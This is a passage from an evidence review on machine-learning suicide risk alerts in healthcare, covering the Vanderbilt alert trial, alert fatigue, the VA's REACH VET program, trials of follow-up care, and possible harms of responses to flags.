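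The early predictions were poorly calibrated because the developers had trained the model on 3,250 people who had attempted suicide and 12,695 who had not, a far higher share of attempts than in any hospital. They used outcomes from the first five months to correct the predictions for the next five. Accuracy also varied by setting. The AUC for attempts within 30 days was 0.84 in the adult hospital and 0.70 in the emergency department, but only 0.54 in psychiatric settings, which is little better than guessing. Most patients there have the risk factors the model uses, and staff are already treating them for suicidal thoughts.

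The silent run also produced the figures mentioned earlier, one attempt for every 271 of the highest-scoring patients and one case of suicidal ideation for every 23. Walsh and colleagues call these the numbers needed to screen (1 ÷ PPV). The trial's threshold was a predicted risk of 2%, where the top tenth of scores began in the parts of the hospital that did not already screen everyone. An attempt followed 29 of the 6,517 predictions above that threshold, or one in 225 (about 0.4%), so the 2% marked a position in the ranking rather than the patients' real risk.

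### The pop-up and the icon

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month trial that began in August 2022 in three clinics, for movement disorders, neuromuscular disorders, and behavioral and cognitive neurology. Some of their patients, such as those with Huntington's disease, have an increased risk of suicide, but the clinics did not routinely ask every patient about it. In the trial, software scored each patient's risk at check-in. It flagged 596 of 7,732 visits, about 8%, and randomly assigned each flagged visit to one kind of alert.

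In one group, a window opened over the clinician's work, and an icon stayed in the chart after the clinician dismissed the window. In the other, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in the panel that summarizes the patient's details, and the clinician had to move the cursor over them to see the same window, with the same options.

| | Pop-up and icon | Icon only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged visits | 289 | 307 |
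| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Assessment documented in the notes | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |
| Suicidal ideation or attempt recorded within 30 days | 0 | 0 |

The 18-fold effect that Walsh and colleagues report for the pop-up is a ratio of odds. Clinicians decided to assess about 11 times as often with the pop-up, and documented an assessment about six times as often. Documented assessments are the safer comparison, because a decision was only a click in the alert window, and nearly half of those clicks in the pop-up group had no matching assessment in the notes. Some clinicians may have asked about suicide without writing it down, and others may have clicked without asking. The pop-up still produced one additional documented assessment for every five or six times it appeared.

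The assessments seem to have turned up little. Clinicians typed 40 comments into the alert window, including 32 about whether the patient had been screened and whether the result was negative, and four in which the clinician considered the alert inappropriate for that patient. The hospital's records show no suicidal ideation, suicide attempts, psychiatric admissions or related emergency visits within 30 days of any flagged visit, in either group.

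That is a surprisingly low number for a group the model rated as high risk. The average predicted risk was a little over 3%, or about 19 attempts among 561 patients. Based on the silent run, two or three attempts is more realistic, so seeing none could be chance. But at a rate of one case in 23, about 25 patients should have had suicidal ideation on record. The silent run covered hospital, emergency and surgery patients, so the model may do worse in neurology clinics. Clinicians may also have left some suicidal thoughts out of the record, and the trial would have missed anyone treated elsewhere.

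The Vanderbilt trial shows that the form of an alert changes what clinicians do, but it was too small to detect a drop in suicide attempts. If the risk of an attempt without help is one in 225, and a good response prevents 17% of attempts (the figure Ross and colleagues assumed for a safety plan and calls), a trial would need about 110,000 flagged visits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Both groups in the Vanderbilt trial also had some form of alert, so the only comparison with ordinary care is with similar patients a year earlier. The trial that Stumbo and colleagues planned has suicide attempts as its main outcome.

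### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts after seeing many that needed no action. The Vanderbilt trial hardly tested it, because the 71 clinicians received only 289 pop-ups in six months, or about four each. A therapist in the earlier hypothetical clinic would get that many in three weeks at the strict threshold and in less than a week at the lenient one. Nobody knows whether clinicians would still respond to 42% of alerts at those rates.

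Suicide alerts also add to the many automated alerts clinicians already receive. Bentley, Zuromski and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Machine Learning Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Clinical Practice*, held focus groups with 40 clinicians at Massachusetts General Hospital in early 2020. Just over a third of the clinicians received more than 20 automated alerts of all kinds each week, and 53% said they got too many. In seven of the ten groups, someone worried about fatigue or becoming desensitized to suicide alerts in particular.

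The best measurements of alert fatigue come from other kinds of alert. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied reminders in primary care, such as prompts for overdue tests. Clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received in a visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. If suicide alerts work the same way, a hospital could keep them effective by removing other alerts, and it should avoid showing clinicians the same suicide alert at every visit after they have dealt with it.

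An alert can be useful even when it needs no emergency response. In a trial of a phone app for body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance, answers to weekly surveys triggered 12 risk alerts. *The Prevalence and Incidence of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior* reports that study clinicians telephoned the participants, reached all but one within hours, and judged everyone to be at low risk in the near future. The clinicians also made or reviewed a safety plan with the people they reached, so the calls may have been worth making even though all 12 alerts were, on a strict count, false alarms. Such alerts probably wear clinicians down less when the clinicians feel they have done something useful.

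A hospital can also reserve the pop-up for patients with the highest scores and show only an icon for the rest. Al-Juhani and colleagues mention tiers of this kind, which hospitals already use for sepsis. At Vanderbilt, clinicians documented an assessment at 4% of flagged visits when the alert was only an icon, which suggests that most alerts in the lower tier would have no effect.

### Automation bias

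Automation bias is the opposite danger, in which a clinician accepts the machine's output over their own evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced also fell, from 82% to 45%.

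Nothing similar appears to have happened at Vanderbilt, where clinicians declined to act on most pop-ups. But suicide alerts may create a different pressure to comply. Legal liability came up in all ten of Bentley and colleagues' focus groups, and more often than any other barrier. Clinicians feared that a court would blame them if they sent a flagged patient home and the patient died. A clinician with that fear might admit a patient they believe is safe, even without trusting the software.

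The bias can also lead clinicians to read too much into the absence of a pop-up, and the Vanderbilt figures hint at this. In the year before the trial, clinicians documented an assessment at 8% of visits by patients with similar scores. During the trial, they did so at 4% of visits by patients with only an icon. Chance alone would rarely produce a drop that large. Since the same clinicians saw both kinds of alert, some may have learned to wait for a pop-up before asking. The comparison with the previous year isn't randomized, so other changes in the clinics could explain the drop. A hospital that introduces pop-ups should still check how often clinicians ask the patients who don't trigger one.

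### Reasons, timing and a next step

All ten focus groups wanted to see which facts in the record had raised a patient's score, and nine wanted to see how the score had changed over time. Knowing that a score rose after a missed appointment and a new prescription gives a clinician specific things to ask about, which the score alone does not. But Bentley and colleagues warn that a list of reasons can mislead, because clinicians may mistake a predictor for a cause. For example, if frequent emergency visits raise the score, discouraging the visits will not make the patient safer.

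Clinicians disagree about how the information should reach them. In seven groups, people wanted the software to push it to them, and in two they preferred to look it up. Walsh and colleagues cite research on medication alerts in which clinicians preferred passive alerts but admitted that they might overlook them. Preferences are therefore a poor guide to what will work, and the trial result should count for more.

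Deciding when to show the alert is harder. In *Exploring the Perspectives of Pediatric Health Care Providers, Youth Patients, and Caregivers*, Dayal, Yang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 45 clinicians who treat young people, and 62% wanted a flag for imminent risk shown before the visit. An early flag gives clinicians time to prepare, but the patient may not turn up, and several clinicians worried about being responsible for patients they could not reach. Vanderbilt's software avoided this problem by calculating the score at check-in.

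Dayal and colleagues interviewed a young patient who doubted that software could recognize imminent risk, since it would know about visits but not "personal stuff". On timing, one patient said that a doctor who spent a twisted-ankle visit asking about depression would not seem to be listening.

Questionnaires offer some evidence on timing. *Asynchronous Versus Synchronous Screening for Depression and Suicidality* (Sattler, 2024) compared 1,683 patients who reported thoughts of death or self-harm on the PHQ-9, either online before an appointment or at the clinic. The odds of a follow-up Columbia assessment were 2.4 times as high for those who answered in advance, and their odds of a referral to psychiatry were 77% lower. Perhaps clinicians with more notice followed up themselves instead of referring the patient. But patients chose when to answer, and the two groups differed in how depressed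 they were, so the timing may not be the cause. Hispanic patients and those on Medicare, the US insurance program mainly for older people, were less likely to answer in advance, so a clinic that relied on early answers would get less notice about them.

Guidance on what to do after an alert matters most to staff who rarely deal with suicide. In *It's so scary, and you're so alone with it*, an interview study in primary care, clinicians wanted to "at least know what to do next". Nurses and medical assistants asked for something close to a decision tree, while several other clinicians wanted guidance that left room for judgment. In Boston, four groups wanted the software to recommend specific interventions and three did not. Only two of the ten groups mentioned safety plans or other brief treatments for suicidal patients when describing what they already did, so if an alert just reads "high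 risk", many clinicians may think only of referral or the emergency department.

Neurologists who helped plan Vanderbilt's alert had asked for a better way to record an assessment, so the team built a form based on the Columbia scale and linked it to the alert. The form covers the assessment questions but does not recommend treatment. Walsh and colleagues list treatment recommendations as work for later versions.

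### Combining the score with an interview

Clinicians usually follow an alert by questioning the patient, so its value depends partly on what the score adds to the patient's answers. *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* (Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues, 2022) compared the two using 120,398 visits at Vanderbilt, where staff asked the Columbia questions while the model ran silently. For suicide attempts within 30 days, the model alone had an AUC of 0.73, a statistical model based on the Columbia answers had 0.82, and combinations of the two had 0.87 to 0.89.

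The improvement is real, but it does not occur among the patients at the top of the ranking.

| Highest 5% of scores | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---:|---:|
| Health-record model | 17% | 0.6% |
| Columbia answers | 73% | 2.5% |
| Combined | 70–76% | 2.3–2.6% |

At this threshold, a hospital that already asked the Columbia questions would gain almost nothing from the model. The model is more useful at lower thresholds, because most patients answer "no" to every question and only the model can rank them against each other. As the prediction window lengthened from seven days to 180, the AUC of the Columbia answers fell from 0.84 to 0.77, while the model's rose from 0.73 to 0.76. We would expect this if the answers capture a current crisis and the record captures longer-term risk.

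How the model is combined with screening questions also matters. In series, only patients with a high score are asked the questions, and only those who then answer "yes" count as at risk. The Vanderbilt trial used its model this way to prompt an assessment. In parallel, either a high score or a "yes" is enough. *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* (Goklish, Haroz and colleagues, 2026) tested both arrangements on 26,896 emergency visits to an Indian Health Service hospital. The questions came from the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ), a short set of yes-or-no items, and the outcome was a suicide attempt or death within 90 days.

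| | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---:|---:|
| ASQ alone | 18% | 2.2% |
| Model alone, top 5% | 43% | 3.5% |
| Series: both positive | 13% | 5.0% |
| Parallel: either positive | 48% | 2.7% |
| Parallel, with the model's top 25% | 80% | 1.2% |

The series arrangement has the best PPV but misses seven of every eight cases. Only about 30% of the cases the model flagged also had a positive ASQ, so a clinician who closed the alert as soon as the patient said "no" would have dismissed most of these cases. None of the patients who died by suicide had screened positive in the 90 days before their death. When a patient denies suicidal thoughts after an alert, the clinician still has reason to keep talking, for instance about recent losses or access to firearms, and to offer a follow-up visit.

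The questions did far better in Nashville than at the Indian Health Service hospital. Nobody has validated the ASQ in American Indian populations, and staff gave it on paper at some visits and aloud at others. The model had the advantage of training on local data, including earlier screening results. Its likelihood ratio was between nine and ten, compared with 1.3 for the model that Haroz and colleagues tested on Native American patients in 2024. Only 55 patients had the outcome, though, so all these figures are rough. A hospital should find out which method works better for its own patients before making one depend on the other.

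### Asking everyone

Instead of using a model, a hospital could ask every patient the screening questions. Healio's *Suicide prevention more feasible using AI-powered screening alerts* (2025) quotes Colin Walsh, who led the Vanderbilt trial, as objecting that universal screening "isn't practical in every setting." In the neurology clinics, it would have meant about 60 conversations each working day instead of fewer than five. Asking need not take long, though. At one minute per patient, which the Vanderbilt team assumed in its silent run, 7,732 visits would take about 130 hours, or less than two hours per clinician over six months. More effort goes into making sure that staff really ask and responding to everyone who says "yes".

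Parkland Health, a large public health system in Dallas, has screened every patient for suicide risk since 2015. Psychiatric News' *Universal Suicide Screening Uncovers Many Hidden At-Risk Patients* (2026) summarizes a study of 5.2 million visits from the five years before the program began and the five years after. Staff identified suicide risk at 0.7% of visits before and 3.5% after. In outpatient clinics, the figure rose from 0.04% to 1.6%. The largest relative gains were among older adults, Black patients, people who were divorced, separated or widowed, and uninsured people who paid for their own care or relied on charity. Levis and colleagues found that the VA's model tended to miss older veterans, so screening everyone may reach some of the people that forecasts miss.

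These figures count visits, so one patient who came often could add many cases. More psychiatric patients also came to Parkland after a nearby psychiatric facility closed in 2018, which would have raised the rate without any screening but is unlikely to explain a 40-fold rise in outpatient clinics. Among Spanish-speaking patients, staff still identified risk at fewer than 1% of visits, perhaps because of language or cultural barriers. The study measured how many people at risk Parkland found, and finding more does not show that fewer died.

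To prepare for the extra work, Parkland hired 12 psychiatric social workers, trained all its nurses, and programmed the electronic record to start a response based on the patient's answers, according to Relias Media's *Health system screens all patients for suicide risk*. Nurses and other staff were soon completing 40,000 to 50,000 screenings a month, according to MDedge, a medical news site. If 3.5% of those were positive, 1,400 to 1,750 patients a month would need follow-up. Kimberly Roaten, a behavioral health leader at Parkland, told MDedge that the cost and workload had been minimal because only the patients at highest risk get the most expensive help. The researchers are more cautious and want a careful count of what it takes to follow up patients who screen positive but are in no immediate danger.

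Other hospitals don't always screen everyone. Staff completed the screen at 89% of visits in *Retrospective Evaluation of the Implementation of Universal Suicide Risk Screening for Youth*, a study of young people having surgery or other procedures, and at 85% in *Feasibility and importance of universal suicide screening in a pediatric emergency department*. Staff at the Indian Health Service hospital documented it at only 63% of visits. A model could flag some of the patients they missed.

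Goklish and colleagues note that the US Preventive Services Task Force considers the evidence insufficient to establish the benefits of universal suicide screening. *Beyond Risk Prediction*, a 2026 review, finds support for universal screening in emergency departments and specialist mental health services, and for more selective screening where suicide risk is low, as in primary care. An emergency department with social workers on hand could reasonably ask everyone and use a model to flag patients who were not screened or whose denials are doubtful. A neurology clinic without social workers has a better case for pop-up alerts about a few patients, provided it first runs the model silently on its own patients and decides who will help when a patient screens positive.

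## Do flags followed by extra care reduce suicidal behavior?

There is some evidence that flagging patients and offering them extra care reduces suicide attempts, but none so far that it reduces deaths. Most of this evidence comes from REACH VET, the VA's forecasting and outreach program. Over six months, its flagged patients had fewer recorded attempts than expected from comparisons with other patients, but died by suicide about as often as expected. The type of extra care also matters a lot. In a large randomized trial, patients offered a short online course in coping skills harmed themselves more often than patients who got only their usual care.

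### The VA's monthly list

Once a month, the REACH VET software scores the suicide risk of every patient who has used VA health care in the past two years and flags the top 0.1% at each of about 140 facilities, or roughly 6,600 people nationwide. The first model used 61 facts from the health record, such as past suicide attempts, diagnoses and recent emergency visits. VA scientists had started with 381 facts and found that those 61 predicted risk about as well. *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a GAO audit for the US Congress, reports that seven facilities had lists of 16 to 46 flagged patients each in June 2021.

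At each facility, a coordinator opens the list on an internal website and has a week to find a suitable clinician for each veteran and notify that clinician. The coordinator chooses the veteran's mental health clinician if there is one, and otherwise usually the primary care doctor. The clinician has another week to check the record for gaps in care, such as missed appointments that nobody followed up, and to contact the veteran. Both document what they did.

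Clinicians have no script for talking with a flagged veteran. Matthew Miller, the VA's head of suicide prevention, says in Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* that the clinician tells the veteran they have been identified as being at elevated risk, offers help and asks what they think would be useful. That might be a safety plan, more frequent contact, support in coping with a stressful event, or an appointment with another service. According to *The Veterans Health Administration REACH VET Program*, the VA recommends such steps but does not require any of them, because there was little evidence about what works for people selected by a statistical model. Care can therefore vary widely among flagged veterans.

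Some clinicians were reluctant to take part without proof that the program worked. In March 2017, clinicians tried to contact 43% of the veterans on the list and reached 32%. By December 2018, they were trying to contact 86% and reaching 61%. According to the VA's account, clinicians had contacted 98% by October 2020, but that figure counts attempts to make contact. Coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to follow up with veterans who did not respond.

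The model also flags the same veterans repeatedly. Between February 2017 and June 2021, it flagged 98,814 veterans a total of 351,234 times, and more than 1,400 of them over 20 times each. After the first flag, the clinician decides whether another call is needed. About three quarters of the veterans had no high-risk flag from VA staff when the model first identified them, but officials at all seven facilities told GAO that they already knew most of these veterans because they were in care.

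### Attempts and deaths among flagged veterans

Comparing flagged veterans before and after they joined the list would make almost any program look effective, because of regression to the mean. A suicide attempt or a psychiatric admission raises a patient's score, so people tend to join the list at their worst moments, and many would improve without extra help.

In *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) ran the model on old records to find patients it would have flagged in 2014 and 2015, before REACH VET existed. Any improvement in that group happened without the program. VA care had changed in other ways by the program period, 2017 and 2018, so the team also followed patients from both periods who scored in the top 0.3% but below the top 0.1% cutoff. The four groups together had 173,313 people.

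The calculation, known as a triple difference, compares the six months after flagging with the six months before:

effect = (change in top tier − change in next tier, with the program) − (change in top tier − change in next tier, before the program).

With the program, the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt fell by 10 percentage points in the top tier and 4 in the next. Before the program, the falls were 7 and 3 points. The gap between the two tiers' falls therefore grew from 4 points to 6, which gives an estimated effect of −2 points and implies that most of the 10-point fall would have happened anyway.

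The table shows estimates adjusted for age and sex. Safety plans and deaths have no "before" figure, so the team compared them only across the two tiers and the two periods.

| Outcome over six months | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Completed outpatient appointments per patient | +0.31 | 0.06 to 0.55 |
| Outpatient mental health visits per patient | +0.72 | −0.43 to 1.87 |
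| Psychiatric admissions per patient | −0.08 | −0.10 to −0.05 |
| Days with an emergency visit per patient | −0.03 | −0.06 to −0.01 |
| New safety plan, among patients without a recent one | +7.7 points | 5.6 to 9.7 |
| Any recorded suicide attempt | −5 points | −6 to −3 |
| Death by suicide | +0.07 points | −0.06 to 0.19 |

The share of appointments that patients missed was also about one percentage point lower. Most changes in care were small. Among flagged veterans who had no safety plan from the past two years, only 17% got one within six months, up from 13% before the program.

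The result for suicide attempts is the most encouraging, but its size is uncertain. Adjusting for age and sex increased the estimated difference from two points to five, which is surprising because the groups differed by only about three years in average age and had nearly the same share of men. The groups had also begun to diverge slightly on every outcome except appointments before anyone was flagged.

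Changes in record-keeping could make the estimated benefit too small or too large. McCarthy and colleagues point out that staff who watch a patient more closely will record more attempts, which would hide some of the benefit. But if staff had become better at recording the attempts that put people on the list, the later fall would look larger than it was. The design also cannot show which part of the program made a difference, if any did.

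Suicides were too rare to show clearly whether the program reduced them. Within six months, 84 of 30,288 flagged veterans died by suicide (0.28%), compared with 92 of 36,602 in the earlier period (0.25%). *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) later followed a larger group for up to two years. It reports hazard ratios, which compare how quickly suicides occurred in two groups, with a ratio below 1 favoring the program. The ratio was 1.25 over one year (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.67) and 0.92 over two (0.68 to 1.24). The two-year result is compatible with anything from about a third fewer suicides to about a quarter more.

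Dent and colleagues estimate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over one year. They also suggest that the program may prevent attempts without preventing deaths, because people who die are more often older, male and physically ill than those who survive an attempt. Neither evaluation found that the program was saving lives, although David Shulkin, who led the VA when it began, told Government Executive that research had shown this.

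### Women and the second version

In 2024, *Artificial Intelligence*, an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom The Fuller Project, found that the model raised the scores of men who were divorced or widowed but made no equivalent adjustment for women. The model also left out military sexual trauma (sexual assault or harassment during service) and violence by a partner, both of which are linked to suicide among women veterans. About one in three women and one in 50 men tell their VA clinician that they have experienced military sexual trauma. Disabled American Veterans, a charity, had warned that spring that the model used male veterans as its baseline (Government Executive, 2024).

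Miller replied that the developers had considered military sexual trauma along with hundreds of other variables and dropped it because others predicted suicide better. Others may predict better in a model fitted to men and women together. When more than nine in ten of the people who matter to the fit are men, a factor that matters mainly for women adds little to overall accuracy, even if leaving it out makes the forecasts for women much worse. Divorce and widowhood predicted suicide in men but not in women.

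Women made up 4.7% of the October 2020 list but roughly a tenth of VA patients. Like the gaps by race, this gap does not show bias by itself, since male veterans have a higher suicide rate. A model trained on deaths will also rank fewer women highly than one trained on attempts, which widens the gap.

Version 2.0 has been in use since June 2025, according to McCarthy's *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* reports that it includes military sexual trauma and partner violence and no longer uses race or ethnicity. The developers trained it on more than seven million veterans observed between 2016 and 2019, using 650 predictors, including some about the area where a person lives. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* reports, without giving figures, that it identifies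 cases better, concentrates more of the risk in the top group, and performs equitably across demographic groups.

Retraining a model on the records of a minority group of patients may improve forecasts for them more than adding predictors specific to that group. *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* tested both approaches for veterans involved in the legal system, and retraining helped more. Even so, it correctly flagged only about five more patients a month, all of whom attempted suicide and survived. If suicide rates differ between racial groups and nothing else in the record captures the difference, removing race from a model would make it underestimate risk in one group and overestimate it in another.

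No one appears to have published results on suicide attempts or deaths under version 2.0. In September 2026, KTVU's *VA releases annual veteran suicide prevention report, prevention remains top clinical priority* reported that the suicide rate had fallen among veterans enrolled in VA care and risen among other veterans. The new model is unlikely to be the reason, because these annual reports usually run about two years behind and the figures probably predate it. The list also includes so few of the VA patients who die by suicide that even preventing every suicide among the patients on it would barely change the overall rate.

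### A trial of two low-cost offers

The REACH VET evaluations had to estimate what would have happened without the program. In the trial mentioned earlier, reported in *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022), the psychiatrist Gregory Simon and colleagues instead randomized 18,882 outpatients in four US health systems who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on the PHQ-9. The PHQ-9 is a questionnaire rather than a forecasting model, but the trial also tested whether it helps to contact people at risk and offer them extra care.

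The trial had three groups of about 6,200 patients each. The first got usual care. In the second, care managers messaged patients through their online health record and helped them get and continue treatment. The third was invited to take an online course in four skills from dialectical behavior therapy (DBT), a treatment originally developed for people who repeatedly harm themselves: mindfulness, mindfulness of current emotion, paced breathing, and "opposite action", which means acting against an unhelpful urge. Both programs lasted up to a year and supplemented any treatment the patient already had.

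| Offer | Self-harm or suicide within 18 months | Hazard ratio against usual care (97.5% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Usual care only | 3.1% | |
| Care management | 3.3% | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) |
| Online skills training | 3.9% | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |

For every 1,000 people offered the skills course, about eight more harmed themselves. The lower end of the interval is barely above 1, so chance could account for some of the difference. The estimate for self-harm that led to death or a hospital stay was similar, at 1.34, but the interval ran from 0.94 to 1.91. The result does not prove that the course is dangerous, but a service cannot assume an offer is harmless because it is brief, optional and cheap.

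Only 31% of patients took an active part in care management and 39% in skills training. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *UH3 Project* reports that patients who actively declined had the lowest risk, those who started but stopped within three months had the highest, and those who never replied or who continued for longer were in between. These differences don't show that declining protects people or that dropping out harms them, because someone who feels better may see no need to take part, and someone who is getting worse may be unable to keep going. Only the comparison between the randomized groups avoids this problem.

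The researchers, quoted in Psychiatric News (2022), still support systematic efforts to find and help people at risk. They blame the low intensity of these two programs, especially when offered to such a broad group. That explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it, since no group received anything more intensive.

### Safety plans, calls and therapy

Ross and colleagues assumed that safety plans with follow-up calls reduce suicide attempts by 17%, a figure based mostly on research with emergency patients. Those patients have just been through a crisis and already sought help, whereas someone on a monthly list may be surprised to get a call.

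Simon's trial gives a reason to doubt that the assumed 17% reduction carries over. Its confidence interval for care management extends down to 0.84, a 16% reduction, and so just excludes 17%. Care management by message differs from a safety plan and telephone calls, though, and the calls might do better. The care managers had 14 hours of initial training, according to *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*. Nobody checked the content of their messages in detail, because the researchers wanted to test the program as an ordinary clinic would run it.

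Full-length DBT has stronger results. A 2021 trial by Asarnow and colleagues, described in *Pharmacological and Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Non-Suicidal Self-Injury*, assigned 173 adolescents to six months of DBT or supportive therapy. At the end of treatment, 44.2% of the DBT group had stopped harming themselves, compared with 27.3% of the supportive therapy group. Six months later the figures were 49.3% and 29.7%, or one more young person who had stopped for every five treated with DBT. In a trial of 240 adults with borderline personality disorder, six months of DBT worked about as well as 12, so a service might treat twice as many people with the same staff.

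Even the shorter course is much more intensive than four skills on a website. *The Effectiveness of Dialectical Behavior Therapy in Reducing Self‐Directed Violence and Suicidality* covers DBT in ordinary services, and one British trial it includes provided 48 hours of individual therapy and 120 hours of group sessions over 48 weeks, plus phone coaching. The therapists had 12 days of training. A health system could not offer that to thousands of flagged patients a month, and many patients would not accept it.

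The people in these trials also differ from those a model like REACH VET selects. Asarnow's patients were aged 12 to 18, and nearly three quarters of the British trial's participants were women with an average age of 35. The veterans REACH VET flagged were 93% men, with an average age of 50. A treatment that helps teenagers stop harming themselves may do much less for a man in his fifties who has never harmed himself but is at high risk of dying by suicide.

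### High risk and likely benefit

A risk model ranks people by what will happen to them if nothing changes. A service with limited staff needs to know whom its help would change most. The two are related by a simple formula:

expected benefit = risk without the offer × proportion by which the offer reduces it.

Suppose one veteran has a 4% risk of attempting suicide in the next year but already sees a psychiatrist every week. A call from the program might lower that risk by 5%, which would prevent two attempts for every 1,000 such veterans. Another veteran has a 1% risk but has stopped coming to appointments. If a call gets him back into treatment and lowers his risk by 40%, it would prevent four attempts per 1,000. A risk model would rank the first veteran higher, although calling veterans like the second would prevent twice as many attempts.

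VA officials have seen signs of this in REACH VET, where internal evaluations suggested that the model may mainly flag veterans who already receive the VA's most intensive mental health care. The officials told GAO they wanted to combine the risk score with signs that a patient is becoming less engaged in treatment, and had proposed a pilot. An official at one facility thought the program helped most with patients who had no contact with mental health services, such as people newly diagnosed with cancer whom the model flagged because of their many hospital stays.

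Ronald Kessler, the Harvard researcher who helped refine the first model, told Government Executive that applying a different model to recently hospitalized veterans would find three times as many of those who go on to die by suicide, for the same money and effort. This would improve the first half of the formula, but it would improve the second half only if those patients lack good follow-up after leaving the hospital or if the program offers something better than their current care.

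Asking for help may also be a useful sign, because someone who has just called a crisis line may be more willing to accept an offer of care. The VA sends supportive letters to veterans after they call its crisis line. MDedge's *What Effect Can a 'Caring Message' Intervention Have?* describes a study of 186,514 callers who were already VA patients. Only 4.8% of them had been on the REACH VET list in the year before their first call, so a program that contacts only people on the list would leave out nearly all of these callers.

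To learn which patients benefit from extra care, developers need data in which patients were offered it at random. Simply comparing treated and untreated patients in old records can make the care look harmful, because clinicians give the most help to the patients they worry about most. With enough randomized data, developers can estimate each type of patient's risk with and without the offer and rank patients by the difference. This takes far more data than a risk model does, because the difference is much smaller than the risk itself.

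### What a convincing trial would need

To test whether flags followed by extra care reduce suicidal behavior, researchers can run the model on everyone and randomly decide which flagged patients get the alert and the extra care. They also have to randomize patients with lower scores if they want to know whether the model chooses the right people. If the extra care helps lower-scoring patients just as much, the flag adds little except a way to ration that care.

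The necessary size depends mostly on the outcome. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a standard approximation is

patients per group = 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²,

where *p* is the average risk across the two groups and *d* is the difference between them. The first two rows below use risks from REACH VET and Simon's trial, and the third is hypothetical.

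| Outcome and risk without extra care | Per group, if care prevents 17% | Per group, if care prevents 50% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suicide within six months, 0.28% | 180,000 | 17,000 |
| Self-harm within 18 months, 3.1% | 16,000 | 1,500 |
| Suicide attempt within six months, 10% | 4,600 | 440 |

By this measure, Simon's trial was large enough to detect a reduction of a little over a quarter, but could easily have missed one of 17%. A trial with deaths as its main outcome would need to enroll most of the patients in a national health system. It is more practical to count attempts along with deaths, as Stumbo and colleagues plan to do, and to combine the deaths from several trials later. Trials that randomize whole clinics need more patients than the table shows, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes.

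Even an effective treatment may do little to reduce self-harm across a whole group if few people attend. Suppose a therapy halves self-harm among those who attend, but only a third of the people offered it do so. If those who attend have the same underlying risk as those who don't, self-harm in the whole group falls by about 17%, and the trial needs 16,000 people per group instead of the 1,500 it would need if everyone attended. Leaving out the people who never attended would bring back the bias that randomization removed. It is better to run a small trial first to find out how many flagged patients accept the offer.

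A trial could also be too small if its planners overestimate the suicide risk. In its account of REACH VET, the VA anticipated more than 89 suicides a year among about 6,500 flagged veterans, or 1.4%. In the evaluation, 0.28% of newly flagged veterans died by suicide in six months, or less than 0.6% a year at the same rate. The gap may be partly because the monthly list also includes veterans whom the model has flagged many times. A trial of newly flagged veterans that assumed the 1.4% risk would have less than half the participants it needed.

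Finally, researchers have to record the outcome the same way in both groups. If they rely on clinicians' notes, the group that gets more calls will have more chances to disclose an attempt, and an effective program could look useless. Interviewing everyone on the same schedule would help, as would counting hospital treatment for self-harm wherever it takes place. To count deaths, researchers have to wait for death certificates. McCarthy notes that VA sites' own reports identify only about one in three suicides among patients in VA care.

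## How can the response to a flag cause harm?

A response to a flag can expose a secret, bring police to someone's home or put them in a hospital against their will. More forceful responses can do more harm to people who did not need them, but researchers have measured that harm carefully only for hospitalization. One large study found that hospitalization nearly doubled the risk of dying by suicide or overdose in the next three months for patients who were borderline cases for admission. Another found that hospitalization had no effect on later suicide attempts on average, but greatly reduced them among people who had made an attempt within the past day. The evidence on milder responses comes mostly from surveys and individual cases.

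### A question from a clinician

Asking patients about suicide probably does not put the idea into their heads, though some clinicians worry that it does. In a 2005 trial, Madelyn Gould and colleagues gave more than 2,000 high school students in New York State a survey either with or without questions about suicide. Two days later, students who had answered the suicide questions were not significantly more distressed or more likely to report suicidal thoughts than the others.

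Most young people don't seem to mind such questions either. *Stakeholder Attitudes Toward the Implementation of School-Based, Universal, Mental Health Screening* describes a study in which 272 boys aged 14 to 16 filled in a questionnaire about self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The questions did not seem intrusive to 81% of the boys, and 72% thought the exercise worthwhile. In a New Zealand study of mental health screening, however, nine of 21 students worried about the privacy of their answers.

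Those students answered the same questions as everyone around them. A patient who learns that software singled them out may feel differently, so a clinician might do better to ask about the patient's life than to open with the score. What follows the question can also cause harm. In Simon's trial, outpatients offered a short online skills course harmed themselves more often than those who got usual care.

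### A call to the family

A school counselor in Vancouver, Washington, told the Seattle Times and the Associated Press (AP) that parents often have no idea their child is suicidal, and that a call can get the child help (Bryan and Lurye, 2025, *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*). The counselor receives three or four alerts a month from Gaggle, a program that scans what students write on school accounts. In about half of these cases, the district contacts the parents immediately.

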